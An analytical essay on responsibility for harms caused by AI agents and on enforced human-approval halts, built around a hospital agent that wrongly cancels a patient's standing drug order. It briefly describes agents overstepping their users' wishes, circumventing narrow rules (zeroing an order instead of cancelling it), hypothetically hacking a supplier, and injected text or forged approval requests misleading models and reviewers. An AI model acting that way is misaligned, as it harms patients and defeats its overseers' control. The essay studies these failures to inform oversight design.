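Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept Sparrow's view that neither the programmer nor the machine can fairly take the blame for what a fully autonomous weapon does. They propose to fill the gap by having a president or a general agree beforehand to take the blame, and the punishment, for whatever such weapons do, even if only the agreement connects her to a particular killing. They call this "blank check" responsibility. A ship's captain accepts something similar by taking command, because she answers for her officers' conduct even when nobody can trace it to her.

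An officer's acceptance of responsibility for the robots has to be informed and voluntary. If someone forces the officer to sign, the person who forced them is responsible instead. In return for accepting responsibility, the officer gets the prestige of the post and credit for anything the robots do well. Champagne and Tonkens, who do not endorse such weapons, expect that a person who faces punishment for a robot's crimes will examine the robot carefully before using it. They argue against deploying the weapons if nobody is willing to sign.

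The hospital's manager could sign an undertaking of this kind when she takes her job. The pharmacist's click is harder to treat as one, even if the button were labelled "I accept responsibility for this action". He has to press something to get on with his shift, and there is too little information on the screen for him to know what he would be accepting.

Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, asks whether people can make themselves responsible by saying so, as they can create a duty by promising. He thinks they can't make themselves blameworthy this way, because blame implies fault. The manager's signature cannot make blame appropriate if she was not at fault, just as people do not come to deserve hatred by declaring that they do. If she was at fault, she deserves blame whether or not she signed.

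Criminal law sometimes punishes without proof of fault, so Champagne and Tonkens might argue only for legal punishment. Kiener replies that these offences are mostly minor, usually carry little stigma, and normally burden those who benefit most from the dangerous activity. None of this is true of a commander whose weapon has massacred prisoners. The punishment would be fairer if she could decide case by case whether to accept it, but then whether anyone accepted it would be a matter of luck, and the gap would remain. The example of the captain does not support the proposal either, because relieving a captain of command after a collision she could not have prevented looks more like a rule of the job than a judgement that she did wrong.

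But Kiener argues that people can take on answerability at will. They then owe the victim an explanation, and perhaps also an apology, continued concern and steps to prevent a repetition. He builds on David Owens's theory that promises bind because people have an interest in controlling what others owe them. Someone who receives a promise can insist on it or let the other person off. Kiener thinks victims have a similar interest. They want to be owed an explanation, not just given one out of kindness, and the power to demand or waive it gives them an active part in what happens after the harm.

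Only people who helped to develop or use the system can take on this responsibility, since an apology from a stranger would be meaningless or even insulting. An apology means more from someone who was closer to the harm, as the pharmacist was to the missed dose, or whose contribution mattered more, as the manager's did. Either of them could take responsibility after the event, whereas Champagne and Tonkens consider only agreements made in advance.

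People could also decline to answer for what a machine does. Kiener argues that refusing can be wrong when the harm is severe and nobody else is in a position to answer for it, but he concedes that there is no guarantee that anyone will. He therefore suggests making acceptance a condition of certain jobs. Requiring people to explain themselves is easier to defend than requiring them to accept blame, because it is a much lighter burden. But making this a job requirement also changes the theory, because a manager would then answer for the agent because of her role, whether or not she was willing to at the time.

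### Moral entanglement

In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) argues that people can owe a response to harm even if they have neither agreed to anything nor done anything wrong. Suppose a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner. Everyone expects the child's parents to apologise, make sure the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they merely told the child off, as a stranger at the next table might, they would have misunderstood something about being a parent. Bernard Williams described a similar case, in which a lorry driver who has taken every care runs over a child. The driver is not to blame, but his relation to the death differs from a bystander's.

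Goetze calls this relation "moral entanglement". It arises when it is unclear where a person's agency ends and someone or something else's begins. Software designers are in this position because they choose the training data, decide what behaviour to reward and judge when training is complete. Their intentions shape what the system does even when they cannot predict it. If the system causes harm, they should apologise, explain what happened, offer compensation where they can, and repair the system or perhaps stop working on it. Goetze thinks those who deploy the system are entangled with it too.

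This fits the provider's engineers and the manager well. It also seems to include the clerk who corrected the agent about the surgical gloves, since that correction became the rule that misfired. Few people would say the clerk owes the patient an apology. Goetze can reply that entanglement comes in degrees, and that a weak one gives a person some reason to respond but no obligation. But Goetze measures an entanglement's strength by how important the connection is to the person's identity. Oddly, a pharmacist devoted to his patients would then owe more than a manager who regards her work as just a job, even though the manager had far more influence over what the agent could do. Influence would be a better measure, and Goetze partly relies on it in arguing that computing professionals have a special duty because they are best placed to anticipate and correct harm.

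A halt can involve a person in an outcome he would otherwise have had no part in. When the agent cancelled the order by itself, the pharmacist just happened to be on duty. Once he has pressed "approve", he is more like the lorry driver. He will probably feel terrible, and it would be strange if he did not want to speak to the patient, but none of this shows that he deserves blame.

### Answering for the rules

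Kiener (2024) uses Williams's driver as a prime example of "strict moral answerability". The driver owes an answer for the child's death even though he was not at fault. The word "strict" comes from law, where a strict offence does not require intention, recklessness or negligence. Baum and colleagues, including Kiener, apply the idea to people who put AI agents to work.

The correspondence agent in their main example works for the head of a research group and has a good reason for each meeting it declines. Over a week, though, most of the refusals go to students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. Somebody approving the refusals one at a time would have seen nothing wrong, so even a halt before every action, each reviewed by a careful person, could miss the harm.

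This gives Baum and colleagues a further reason to have the person in charge set the agent's limits beforehand. She writes what they call a normative agenda, which covers:

- the purposes the agent should pursue, and which of them come first;
- what it may and may not do;
- the values and commitments it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case;
- the conditions under which it must hand a decision back, such as high stakes, an unfamiliar situation, uncertainty, or a worrying pattern across many actions.

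After the agent acts, she inspects what it did, looking for patterns as well as single errors, and revises the agenda. An enforced halt is one way to make the agent hand a decision back. People still review some actions, but the agenda determines which ones.

They argue that someone who does this is already meeting a moral obligation:

1. People have an obligation, because of their roles, to guard against the harms that their activities impose on others. A driver must guard against collisions, and a surgeon against injuries in the operating theatre.
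2. The agenda sets out what the person's role requires her to protect, so this kind of oversight also depends on her role.
3. When the activity is putting an AI agent to work, setting and maintaining the agenda is what guarding against those harms consists in.

Overseeing the agent in this way is therefore the same as meeting the obligation. Baum and colleagues then borrow the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's principle that what people must answer for after a harm depends on what they had a duty to guard against before it. After the missed dose, the manager has to show that her rules protected what her job required her to protect and that she checked the agent's work as often as the risk demanded, but not whether she foresaw that this order would be cancelled.

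The third premise is the most doubtful. A hospital can also guard against missed doses by keeping an emergency stock of important drugs, or by having a nurse check each morning that every patient's medicine has arrived. These precautions do not depend on the agent's instructions, and they might have saved the patient. Baum and colleagues say that the person in that role need do nothing further, and that other people have obligations of their own. But ordering emergency stock could easily be part of the same manager's job. Still, the conclusion about answerability does not need this premise. It is enough that the manager had a duty to guard against missed doses and a chance to do something about them.

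The manager owes an answer, which could be a justification or an excuse. She might justify what happened by showing that her rules were right and that the agent applied them correctly. Or she might admit that the rules should have mentioned standing orders but argue that she could not reasonably have known this. She is open to blame only if she can do neither. The patient may demand an answer because the rules were there to protect people like him, and he keeps that right even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent acted as it did.

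### Can someone answer for what she could not foresee?

On David Shoemaker's view, people are answerable for a harm only if it makes sense for them to re-examine and change how they make judgements. If the manager's rules were faultless, there is nothing to change. He also argues that people must have had access to the reasons against what they did, which means they were able to respond to those reasons and had an opportunity to do so in the situation. Nobody has that opportunity if the harm was unforeseeable.

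Kiener accepts that answerability requires an opportunity, but distinguishes the chance to notice and respond to a reason at the moment of acting from the earlier chance to take precautions against a type of harm. Someone who takes precautions is already responding to the reasons against that harm. The manager could not have stopped the cancellation that night, but she had months to guard against missed doses, and Kiener thinks this opportunity is enough.

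Shoemaker could reply that the earlier opportunity makes her answerable for her precautions but not for the missed dose. If she took every reasonable precaution, she responded to the reasons correctly, and it is not obvious why she should owe anything more when the harm happens anyway. In practice the two views would often lead to the same conversation, because she can offer little more than an account of her precautions. But they differ on whether she might owe an apology. If she is answerable only for her precautions, and these were good, she can express sympathy but has nothing to apologise for. Baum and colleagues, however, include apology among the replies she might owe. Anyone who thinks Williams's driver should do more than show his maintenance records will probably agree with them.

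Kiener's reply also depends on how broadly one describes the type of harm. Missed doses are a familiar danger in hospitals, so the manager had a chance to guard against them. If the agent had broken into the supplier's computers to speed up a delivery, it would be much less clear that her job required her to guard against that. The dispute about how specific foresight must be therefore becomes a dispute about what a role covers. This is some progress, because a hospital can write down what a role covers before anything goes wrong.

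### Four ways to fail

Baum and colleagues distinguish four situations, which they call constellations. Applied to the hospital, they might look like this:

| What happened | Who has to answer | A hospital version |
|---|---|---|
| The rules and the follow-up were reasonable, but harm occurred anyway | The person in charge, without blame | The manager required approval for any cancellation affecting a patient, but the supplier had wrongly listed the order as general stock |
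| The person in charge wrote inadequate rules, or neglected to inspect and revise | The person in charge, who may also deserve blame | The manager never considered standing orders, or never read the weekly list of cancellations |
| The rules were good, but the system could not represent them or did not follow them | The provider | The manager's rules protected standing orders, and the agent cancelled one anyway |
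| Several agents were involved, or several people in charge | Left for later work | The hospital's agent and the supplier's agent cancelled the order between them, under different managers |

The first situation is the gap that worried Matthias, and Baum and colleagues say strict answerability closes it. In their view, one party's responsibility does not reduce another's, so more than one party may have to answer in full for the same harm. They therefore expect an abundance of responsibility and think the remaining problem is deciding who should answer first.

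Baum and colleagues' argument closes only part of the responsibility gap. It guarantees that somebody owes the patient an account, as long as that person's role required her to guard against the harm. It does not help a patient who wants to see a culprit punished, because the first situation is, by definition, one where nobody deserves blame. They also treat compensation as a separate question, identifying people the patient could bring a claim against but not saying who must pay.

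Even someone with a duty to explain may be able to explain only part of what happened. The manager can say more than the pharmacist could, because she can explain why she let an agent cancel orders and what she did to prevent mistakes. But she may have no idea why it cancelled a particular order.

The theory also does not fully cover the hospital's situation. It applies to one person supervising one or more agents, and Baum and colleagues say it does not yet extend to several people who share the oversight or to an institution in charge. In the hospital, the manager acts for the institution and the pharmacist shares the oversight as soon as the agent stops to ask him, so the problem of many hands remains. Baum and colleagues also acknowledge the risk that writing and inspecting the rules becomes an empty ritual.

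Baum and colleagues set demanding conditions for using agents at all. The system must be able to hold the agenda as a set of reasons with exceptions, not just as a flat list of rules. People must be able to compare the agent's conduct with the agenda, and their revisions must reach the agent quickly and reliably. Baum and colleagues believe the record of deployed agents suggests that these conditions are not yet met. If so, they say, organisations should hold off on high-risk uses. In that case, the manager may have written excellent rules and still have been wrong to let the agent handle drugs. If she should have known this, she is to blame in the ordinary way. For now, cases where only strict answerability remains may be rarer than they seem.

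Whether the pharmacist is responsible depends on what he could see and do when the agent halted. If he had the orders in front of him, enough time to read them and the authority to refuse, checking cancellations was part of his role, and he should answer for how he did it. If he had only a one-line question and a queue of others behind it, he had little chance to notice the mistake and no earlier chance to prevent it. The manager had that earlier chance when she decided what would stop the agent, what the screen would show and how many questions one person would have to answer in a shift.

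## How does an enforced halt work?

A language model produces only text, including requests to use a tool such as the hospital's ordering system. Other software carries out each request, and that software can block it. Wang, Li and Tian's *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys 21 agent systems in production use, 15 of which prompt a person to approve some actions while the agent is working. Errico's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) specifies in detail how such a check should work.

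### One cancellation, step by step

Suppose the hospital follows Errico's specification, and the agent again decides to cancel the standing order because it looks like a duplicate.

1. The agent requests the cancellation, and control software intercepts the request before it reaches the ordering system. The request names the tool, the operation and the order number. The software adds the time, the identities of the agent and the person it works for, and a history of what the agent has read and done in this session.
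2. The software compares the request with the hospital's rules. Errico allows five results: let the action through, block it, change it, hold it for a person's approval, or hold it until more information arrives. The hospital has a rule that a pharmacist must approve any cancellation of a patient's order.
3. The software holds the request. The order stays open, and nothing the agent writes can release it.
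4. The software sends the request to the pharmacist on duty, with the evidence he needs to judge it.
5. The pharmacist approves or refuses. If he approves, the ordering system cancels the order. If he refuses, the order stands and the agent has to plan again.
6. The software stores a signed receipt that lists the action, its context, the rule that applied, the pharmacist's decision and the outcome.

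The fourth step is easy to get wrong. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that an approval request should name the specific action and its key details, so that the person authorises something concrete. If the agent writes the request, the pharmacist will probably read "cancel duplicate order", which repeats the agent's mistake. The control software should instead fetch the details from the ordering system, including which patient each order supplies. Errico cites research in which attackers forged approval requests, so that people saw one action and approved another. An agent can mislead the pharmacist in much the same way by mistake.

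The hospital also has to decide where to put the control software. Errico describes four places:

- A gateway on the network between the agent and its tools is hard for the agent to get around, but it sees little of what the user originally asked for.
- Code inside the agent's own program sees the most context, but a programming error could let a request bypass it.
- A monitor in the operating system is the hardest to bypass, but it sees only low-level events such as a program opening a network connection. It could not tell a cancelled glove order from a cancelled drug order.
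- If the provider runs the agent on its own computers, the provider has to build in a point where the hospital's rules can apply, and the hospital has to trust that it works.

A hospital that rents its agent may have only the last option, though it can also add checks to its own ordering system. The software's location therefore affects who is at fault if a halt fails. If the provider's system let a request through before the hospital's rules could apply, the halt may have failed even though the manager wrote the right rule.

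### Why an instruction in the prompt is not enough

The hospital could more simply add a sentence to the agent's instructions: "Ask a pharmacist before you cancel a patient's order." The agent might usually comply. But the instruction is only more text for the model to interpret, alongside emails, documents and the results of earlier actions. Any of these may contain text that leads the model to ignore the instruction, whether or not an attacker put it there. The model may also try to follow the instruction and still cancel the order because it does not realise that the order belongs to a patient. Wang and colleagues write that relying on a plain-language policy file is "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave".

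Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian compared instructions with enforcement in 144 simulated tasks in personnel management and computer administration. In 120 tasks, the agent lacked a required detail, a confirmed fact or the user's permission, so it was supposed to stop. In the other 24, the user had supplied what the agent needed, so it was supposed to go ahead. They ran seven models with no policy on stopping, with a policy in the prompt, and with software that checked each tool request.

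With no policy, the models stopped in 51% to 80% of the tasks where they should have. The prompt raised this to 63% to 83%, and the software check raised it to 88% to 91%. The prompt's effect on permitted tasks varied by model. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 19 of the 24 permitted tasks with no policy but only one with the prompt, because it kept asking for permission the user had already given. With the software check it completed 22. Three other models completed more permitted tasks with the prompt than without it, so a deployer cannot predict what such an instruction will do.

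These are preliminary results from simulated tasks, and newer models may follow instructions more reliably. But even a perfectly obedient model would have to recognise when the instruction applies. The software check does not entirely remove this problem. Some of its checks were mechanical, such as whether a required field was empty, but it used a second language model to judge whether the user had given permission. The agent cannot skip that check, but the second model can still judge wrongly.

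### When nobody answers

The pharmacist may be with a patient when the request arrives, so the hospital has to decide how long to wait and what happens if no answer comes. Errico recommends refusing an action if nobody approves it in time. For actions waiting for information, the specification requires refusal by default and forbids letting an action through because time has run out.

Refusing a request that nobody answers works well for the cancellation. The order stays open, and at worst the hospital receives some drugs it did not need. But suppose the agent tries to place an urgent order for a drug that is about to run out. If the request expires unanswered, the refusal may cause a missed dose. Approving it automatically would avoid that but would also let through an order for the wrong drug. For actions like this, the manager needs a second person to ask, and perhaps a third.

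An automatic refusal is also the manager's decision rather than the pharmacist's, because she chose the time limit and the default in advance. If refusing was the dangerous option, she has to explain why she chose it, unless the pharmacist had a duty to answer and ignored the request.

### Three kinds of halt

People use the word "pause" for at least three mechanisms, which differ in what ends them.

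| Halt | What ends it | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Timed delay | A set period passes | The software cancels the order after ten minutes unless somebody objects |
| Hold for information | A missing fact arrives | The software waits until the ordering system confirms whether the order supplies a patient |
| Hold for a decision | An authorised person approves or refuses | The pharmacist compares the two orders and keeps the standing one |

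A timed delay gives people a chance to object, but the action goes ahead if nobody does. In the original hospital case, nobody told the pharmacist about the cancellation, so a ten-minute delay would have postponed it without preventing it.

A hold for information can prevent harm without involving anyone. If the ordering system reports that the order supplies a patient, a rule can block the cancellation. Errico requires this kind of hold when a rule depends on a fact the software does not have, when rules of equal priority conflict, or when the system uses a confidence score and it is too low. Actions that depend on the held one must also wait, while unrelated work should continue. If too many actions are waiting, the software must refuse new ones. Such holds can be very short. One of Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's checks queried a system up to five times, half a second apart.

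Only a hold for a decision requires a person to judge the proposed action before it takes effect. It is therefore the only one of the three that could satisfy the control and knowledge conditions at the moment of acting, and only if the person has enough evidence and time. A hold for information can become a hold for a decision if the software cannot find the missing fact and asks somebody.

### Arkin's governor and responsibility advisor

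In the late 2000s, before today's AI agents existed, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed two such controls for armed robots. The first, the ethical governor, sits between the weapons and the part of the robot that proposes an attack. It checks the proposal against prohibitions drawn from the laws of war, and then against the orders for the mission. The robot may fire only if no prohibition applies and the orders require it to. In one simulation, a drone finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. Its orders require it to attack such groups, but a prohibition protects cultural property, so the governor blocks the attack.

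A human operator accepts responsibility before the mission, and the governor does not require anyone's approval for individual attacks. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a second program, the responsibility advisor, that guides the operator through this step. The advisor checks the operator's authority for the mission and the date of their last training. The operator chooses a mission that a commander has already approved. The advisor then displays each obligation to use force in plain language, followed by related cases from the news, and the operator must accept the obligations one at a time. The operator must also accept any prohibition that is new or has changed since their last training. The mission can begin only after the operator types their name to accept responsibility.

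The design makes it much easier to stop the robot from firing than to override a prohibition on firing. One operator can stop it immediately, without giving a reason. To make it fire against a prohibition, the operator must first acknowledge each rule the attack would break, and then two people, ideally the operator and a direct superior, must give coded authorisation. The system then reports the override to higher authorities for review. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wiser to leave this override out, so that the robot can err only by failing to fire.

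They offer the advisor as a reply to Sparrow, who thinks nobody can fairly answer for what a fully autonomous weapon does. They believe people can settle responsibility by assigning it openly at each stage, including to those who write the rules and those who translate them into code. They answer Matthias by limiting the robot's learning. Its ethical rules stay in a form people can read and do not change during a mission, and the operator is told about any change before the next mission.

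This makes the rules predictable, but the robot's perception is less so. The governor can protect a cemetery only if the robot recognises it as one. An operator who accepted the rules would have had no way to foresee the robot mistaking a funeral for a military gathering. The operator's acceptance is better informed than the "blank check" that Champagne and Tonkens proposed, because it covers particular rules for a particular mission. Kiener's objection still applies, though, because typing a name cannot make an operator blameworthy who is not at fault.

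The evidence for the advisor is thin. An experimenter played an untrained user in two scenarios, and the advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. This test showed that the program worked, but not whether a real operator would understand the rules or follow them more closely. Arkin and colleagues planned to study that later. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the US Department of Defense intended to use the design. In an interview with Weng, he said that his group had developed a related governor for health care.

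### Ternary Moral Logic

Goukassian's *Ternary Moral Logic* proposes a pause for AI systems in general. It gives a system three possible responses: proceed (+1), refuse (−1) or pause (0). The pause, called the "Sacred Zero" or "Sacred Pause", applies when the system's confidence falls between its thresholds for refusing and acting. Under a second principle, "No Log = No Action", the software holds the system's output in a buffer until a separate process has written and signed a record.

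The second principle is sensible engineering because it would stop an agent from acting without leaving a record. But the hold it adds is for a technical event and involves no human decision.

Goukassian's descriptions of the Sacred Zero conflict on whether it involves a person. In one place, it flags the system's reasoning while "never halting execution", but in another, it "halts execution" and "humans authorize resumption". Under the first description, the hospital's agent would log a flag and still cancel the order. Under the second, it would wait for a person to decide. Goukassian also says the Sacred Zero can last anywhere from two milliseconds to minutes, and two milliseconds is too short for a pharmacist to compare two orders.

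Several claims in the framework's publicity are unsupported. No law requires anyone to use it, although Goukassian calls it the world's first mandatory framework of its kind. Its website lists the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Amnesty International among six custodians of its records, but neither organisation appears to have confirmed this. The site also says that a missing log creates an irrebuttable presumption of maximum fault under a US statute on destroying evidence. The statute punishes people who knowingly destroy or falsify records to obstruct an investigation, and it contains no such presumption. The site offers chatbot screenshots as evidence of "AI recognition", but they don't show whether the design works.

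### The Accountability Proof Block

Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, concentrates on the moment when a person restarts a halted agent. The halt occurs when the agent's behaviour has drifted too far from an approved baseline and stays there for a set period. The agent cannot change the baseline itself. If automatic recovery fails, a registered person must choose whether to let the agent resume, refuse, or approve a new baseline. An Accountability Proof Block records that choice in three parts:

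- The software assembles an evidence block. It contains the time, a unique event number, the cause of the halt, a score for how far the agent has drifted, and digital fingerprints of the baseline and of the agent's log up to that point.
- The person supplies a decision block, with their identity, their decision, their reason and the scope of what they are allowing.
- The person signs both blocks together with a private key, a secret code that nobody else should have.

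Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and changing either block invalidates it. Fernandez attacked 200 signed blocks in nine ways, such as altering the evidence, forging the signature, substituting another person's name or resubmitting an old approval. The checking software rejected all 1,800 attempts.

A valid signature is therefore strong evidence that somebody used this person's key to sign this decision about this evidence, though a thief with the key could produce an equally valid one. Fernandez states that a signature does not show that the decision was good or that the signer was entitled to make it.

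The signature also cannot show that the signer understood the decision. The evidence block contains a fingerprint of the agent's log rather than the log itself. This string of characters lets an investigator confirm later which log existed at the time, but the pharmacist could sign without opening the log, and the block has no field for what the held action would do to a patient.

One of Fernandez's own experiments illustrates that a valid signature does not prove a person reviewed the decision. In a simulation, the software halted an agent 3,812 times. Automatic recovery dealt with 2,012 of these halts, and the other 1,800 needed a signed decision. A short program made those decisions from the drift score, in the name of the one registered person. With its default settings, it let the agent resume all 1,800 times. With stricter settings, it let the agent resume 1,037 times, refused 727 times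 and called for a new baseline 36 times. The signatures were valid in both cases. The experiment tested whether every halt reached a recorded ending, and every halt did, but a hospital that automated its approvals this way would have valid signatures without any human review.

Fernandez also proves that every halt ends either in automatic recovery or in a signed decision. The proof limits how long the software takes to assemble the evidence, but it assumes that somebody with a key will then sign. If the pharmacist never answers, the agent stays halted.

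For more important decisions, Fernandez lets a hospital require signatures from several people, much like Arkin's two keys. This protects against one stolen key or dishonest approver. It helps less against a misunderstanding, because two pharmacists who see the same misleading screen may both sign.

A signature is therefore good evidence of control but weak evidence of knowledge, the two conditions for blame. The pharmacist can no longer plausibly deny approving the cancellation, unless somebody else had his key. He can still say that nothing on his screen showed that a patient needed the drug.

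### Stopping an agent from outside

In all these designs, a rule or a measurement starts the halt. A person can also order a system to stop. Suppose the hospital has a central switch that stops the agent within half a minute of the manager's order.

Somebody has to notice a problem before giving such an order, and the system keeps working until then. Errico notes that agents can make hundreds of tool requests a minute. At 200 a minute, the hospital's agent could make 100 further requests in that half-minute. An outside stop is therefore a poor defence against a single action that nobody can undo, such as a payment to the wrong account. It is more useful against a problem that builds up, especially one that no rule covers. In the hospital, it could have prevented the next fifty cancellations, though not the first.

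### What a trigger can miss

An enforced halt protects the patient only if something triggers it. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) sets out when software can enforce a rule while an agent is working. The software must be able to see the relevant facts before the action happens, and the rule must be definite and need little ethical or social judgement. Enforcing the rule at that moment makes most sense when a mistake would be hard to undo, since otherwise somebody can correct it later.

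Koch's main example is a purchasing agent. Software can enforce a rule that only approved suppliers receive orders, or that a person must approve any purchase above €5,000. It cannot reliably enforce a rule that the agent must rank suppliers fairly, because people disagree about what fairness requires. Koch assigns that requirement to the design of the ranking, later audits and human review of exceptions.

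The hospital faces the same difficulty. "Do not harm patients" is too vague to enforce. A more definite rule would be "Hold any cancellation of a patient's order for a pharmacist", but it works only if the ordering system records which orders belong to patients. A spending limit would also have been definite, but it would not have helped here because cancelling an order costs nothing. Koch recommends writing down who acts, what they do, what it affects, when the rule applies, what the software does, what evidence it keeps and who owns the rule. Naming the owner matters for responsibility because it tells the patient whom to ask when the rule turns out to be wrong.

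A definite rule can also be too narrow. If the hospital holds only cancellations, the agent might reduce an order's quantity to zero and get the same result. Sometimes no single action breaks a rule, as when Baum and colleagues' correspondence agent turned away mostly students. Errico tries to catch dangerous combinations of actions by checking each request against the session's history, though somebody still has to think of those combinations first. For example, the software can let an agent read customer records and send email, but block an email to an outsider right after the agent has read those records.

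Having the AI stop whenever it detects a moral problem would not replace this work, because an agent that detects no problem will not stop, and nobody will know that it should have. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that agents usually go ahead silently, leaving no record of the information they lacked or the assumptions they made. The hospital's agent detected no problem with the standing order, so it would not have stopped under such a rule.

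Measuring the agent's behaviour from outside might not have helped either, because the danger came from a fact about the patient. Fernandez's trigger responds to drift, but this agent may have consistently treated double orders as mistakes since the clerk corrected it about the gloves, in which case there was no drift to detect. Errico suggests measuring how far an action strays from the user's original request. The software converts both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and subtracts the lists' cosine similarity from one, so closely related meanings score near zero. Cancelling a duplicate order fits a request to keep the hospital's orders tidy, so it would probably score low.

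When a trigger fails in this way, the pharmacist receives no request and the log looks the same as on any other night. The manager may take a quiet week as a sign that the agent is safe. She can partly guard against this by having someone inspect a sample of the actions that did not cause a halt. She could also make the triggers more sensitive, but the pharmacist would then receive more requests and might check each one less carefully.

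The software may also fail to carry out a correctly triggered halt. Khan (2026) found in *Stop Means Stop* that pauses in widely used agent software do not always stop other work running in parallel.

Finally, stopping can do harm. A self-driving car cannot halt in a motorway lane while it waits for an answer. It has to choose and carry out a safe alternative, such as pulling over, without asking anyone. Halts work best when nothing gets worse during the wait. Waiting to cancel a drug order meets that condition, but waiting to order a drug that a patient needs tonight does not.

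## Do people catch errors when a machine stops and asks?

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. For a long time, it asked users for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people answer such requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). A classifier, a separate AI model that decides whether an action may go ahead, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

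Testers refused only 6 commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is called approval fatigue, because people stop paying close attention to what they approve after many harmless requests. But fatigue explains only part of the result, since testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

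Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result. The same announcement made the classifier the default for most subscribers and promoted it as a way to let the agent work longer without interruption. Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. An earlier figure reduces that worry. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The hospital's agent might get a cancellation past the classifier in the same way if the manager had asked the agent to tidy up the orders.

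The testers also had little to lose, because they were not working on their own projects. A pharmacist who knows that a patient depends on an order may check it more carefully. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But people chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The comparison also relies on a model's grading of the harm.

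### How people review in practice

Some people stop answering requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, 158 of which described confirmed harm. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request gave too little information for the user to judge it, as when an agent asks to run an ordinary-looking installation script that could contain anything. A few reports involved both problems. People seldom report a mistake that a reviewer caught, so these figures don't measure how often review works.

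For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee said they read nothing when work was due in three hours. Most respondents said they took more care with requests to change or delete things, but Anthropic's testers usually approved even a clearly dangerous command.

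Part of the problem is the amount there is to review. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even the company's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the person using an agent also has to pursue a goal while judging whether each step is accurate and safe, and whether it is likely to have unwanted consequences.

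Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is much older than AI agents. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found it in both experts and novices, and concluded that training and instructions do not reliably prevent it. In 2022, Ben Green used this kind of evidence to argue that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms give people a task they mostly cannot perform, and make flawed systems look acceptable.

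People can also follow a machine while believing that they are deciding for themselves. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked on a realistic statistical problem with Claude Code. Several decisions had more than one reasonable answer, and the experimenters randomly chose which answer the agent would favour. The analysts went with the agent's answer 86% of the time. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, notes that each decision had two options, so analysts would have matched the agent about half the time without its influence. He also reports that about half of the analysts surveyed afterwards rated the final recommendation as more their own idea than the AI's.

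Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. But the result makes it harder to rely on a reviewer's approval to establish responsibility, because an analyst could sincerely accept responsibility for a choice that a random draw had largely determined.

### Deciding in advance

The hospital could try to spare its pharmacist by writing rules beforehand. Yan (2026) tested this idea in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and spending. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its task and 7 went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

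One group had to approve or refuse every action. For a second group, a model let 8 necessary actions through and referred the other 10, including all 7 that went too far. The third group set rules in advance for the whole day, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The first group blocked 60% of the actions that went too far, the second 54% and the third only 40%. The third group mostly postponed the decision by choosing "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules. Participants in that group personally approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead, and they reported about as much control as the other groups.

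Approving one of these actions was not always a mistake, since a participant may have been glad to have travel insurance that nobody had asked the assistant to buy. The third group also did worse than the other two, but after correction for multiple comparisons, only its difference from the first group was statistically significant.

Some of the postponed decisions would have been easy to settle. Every attempt to read private information went beyond the task, so "never" would have blocked them all without stopping any necessary action. But 23 of 35 people chose "ask", though they could not have known this in advance. The hospital's manager would face the same uncertainty when writing the kind of agenda that Baum and colleagues recommend. If she writes "ask the pharmacist" beside every difficult case, her rule will leave most of the protection to him.

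### A day of halts

Suppose the hospital's agent takes 10,000 actions a day, 10 of which would harm a patient. The trigger stops 90% of the harmful actions and 2% of the rest, so it halts 9 harmful actions and about 200 harmless ones. At a minute each, the pharmacist needs about 3.5 hours a day to review them.

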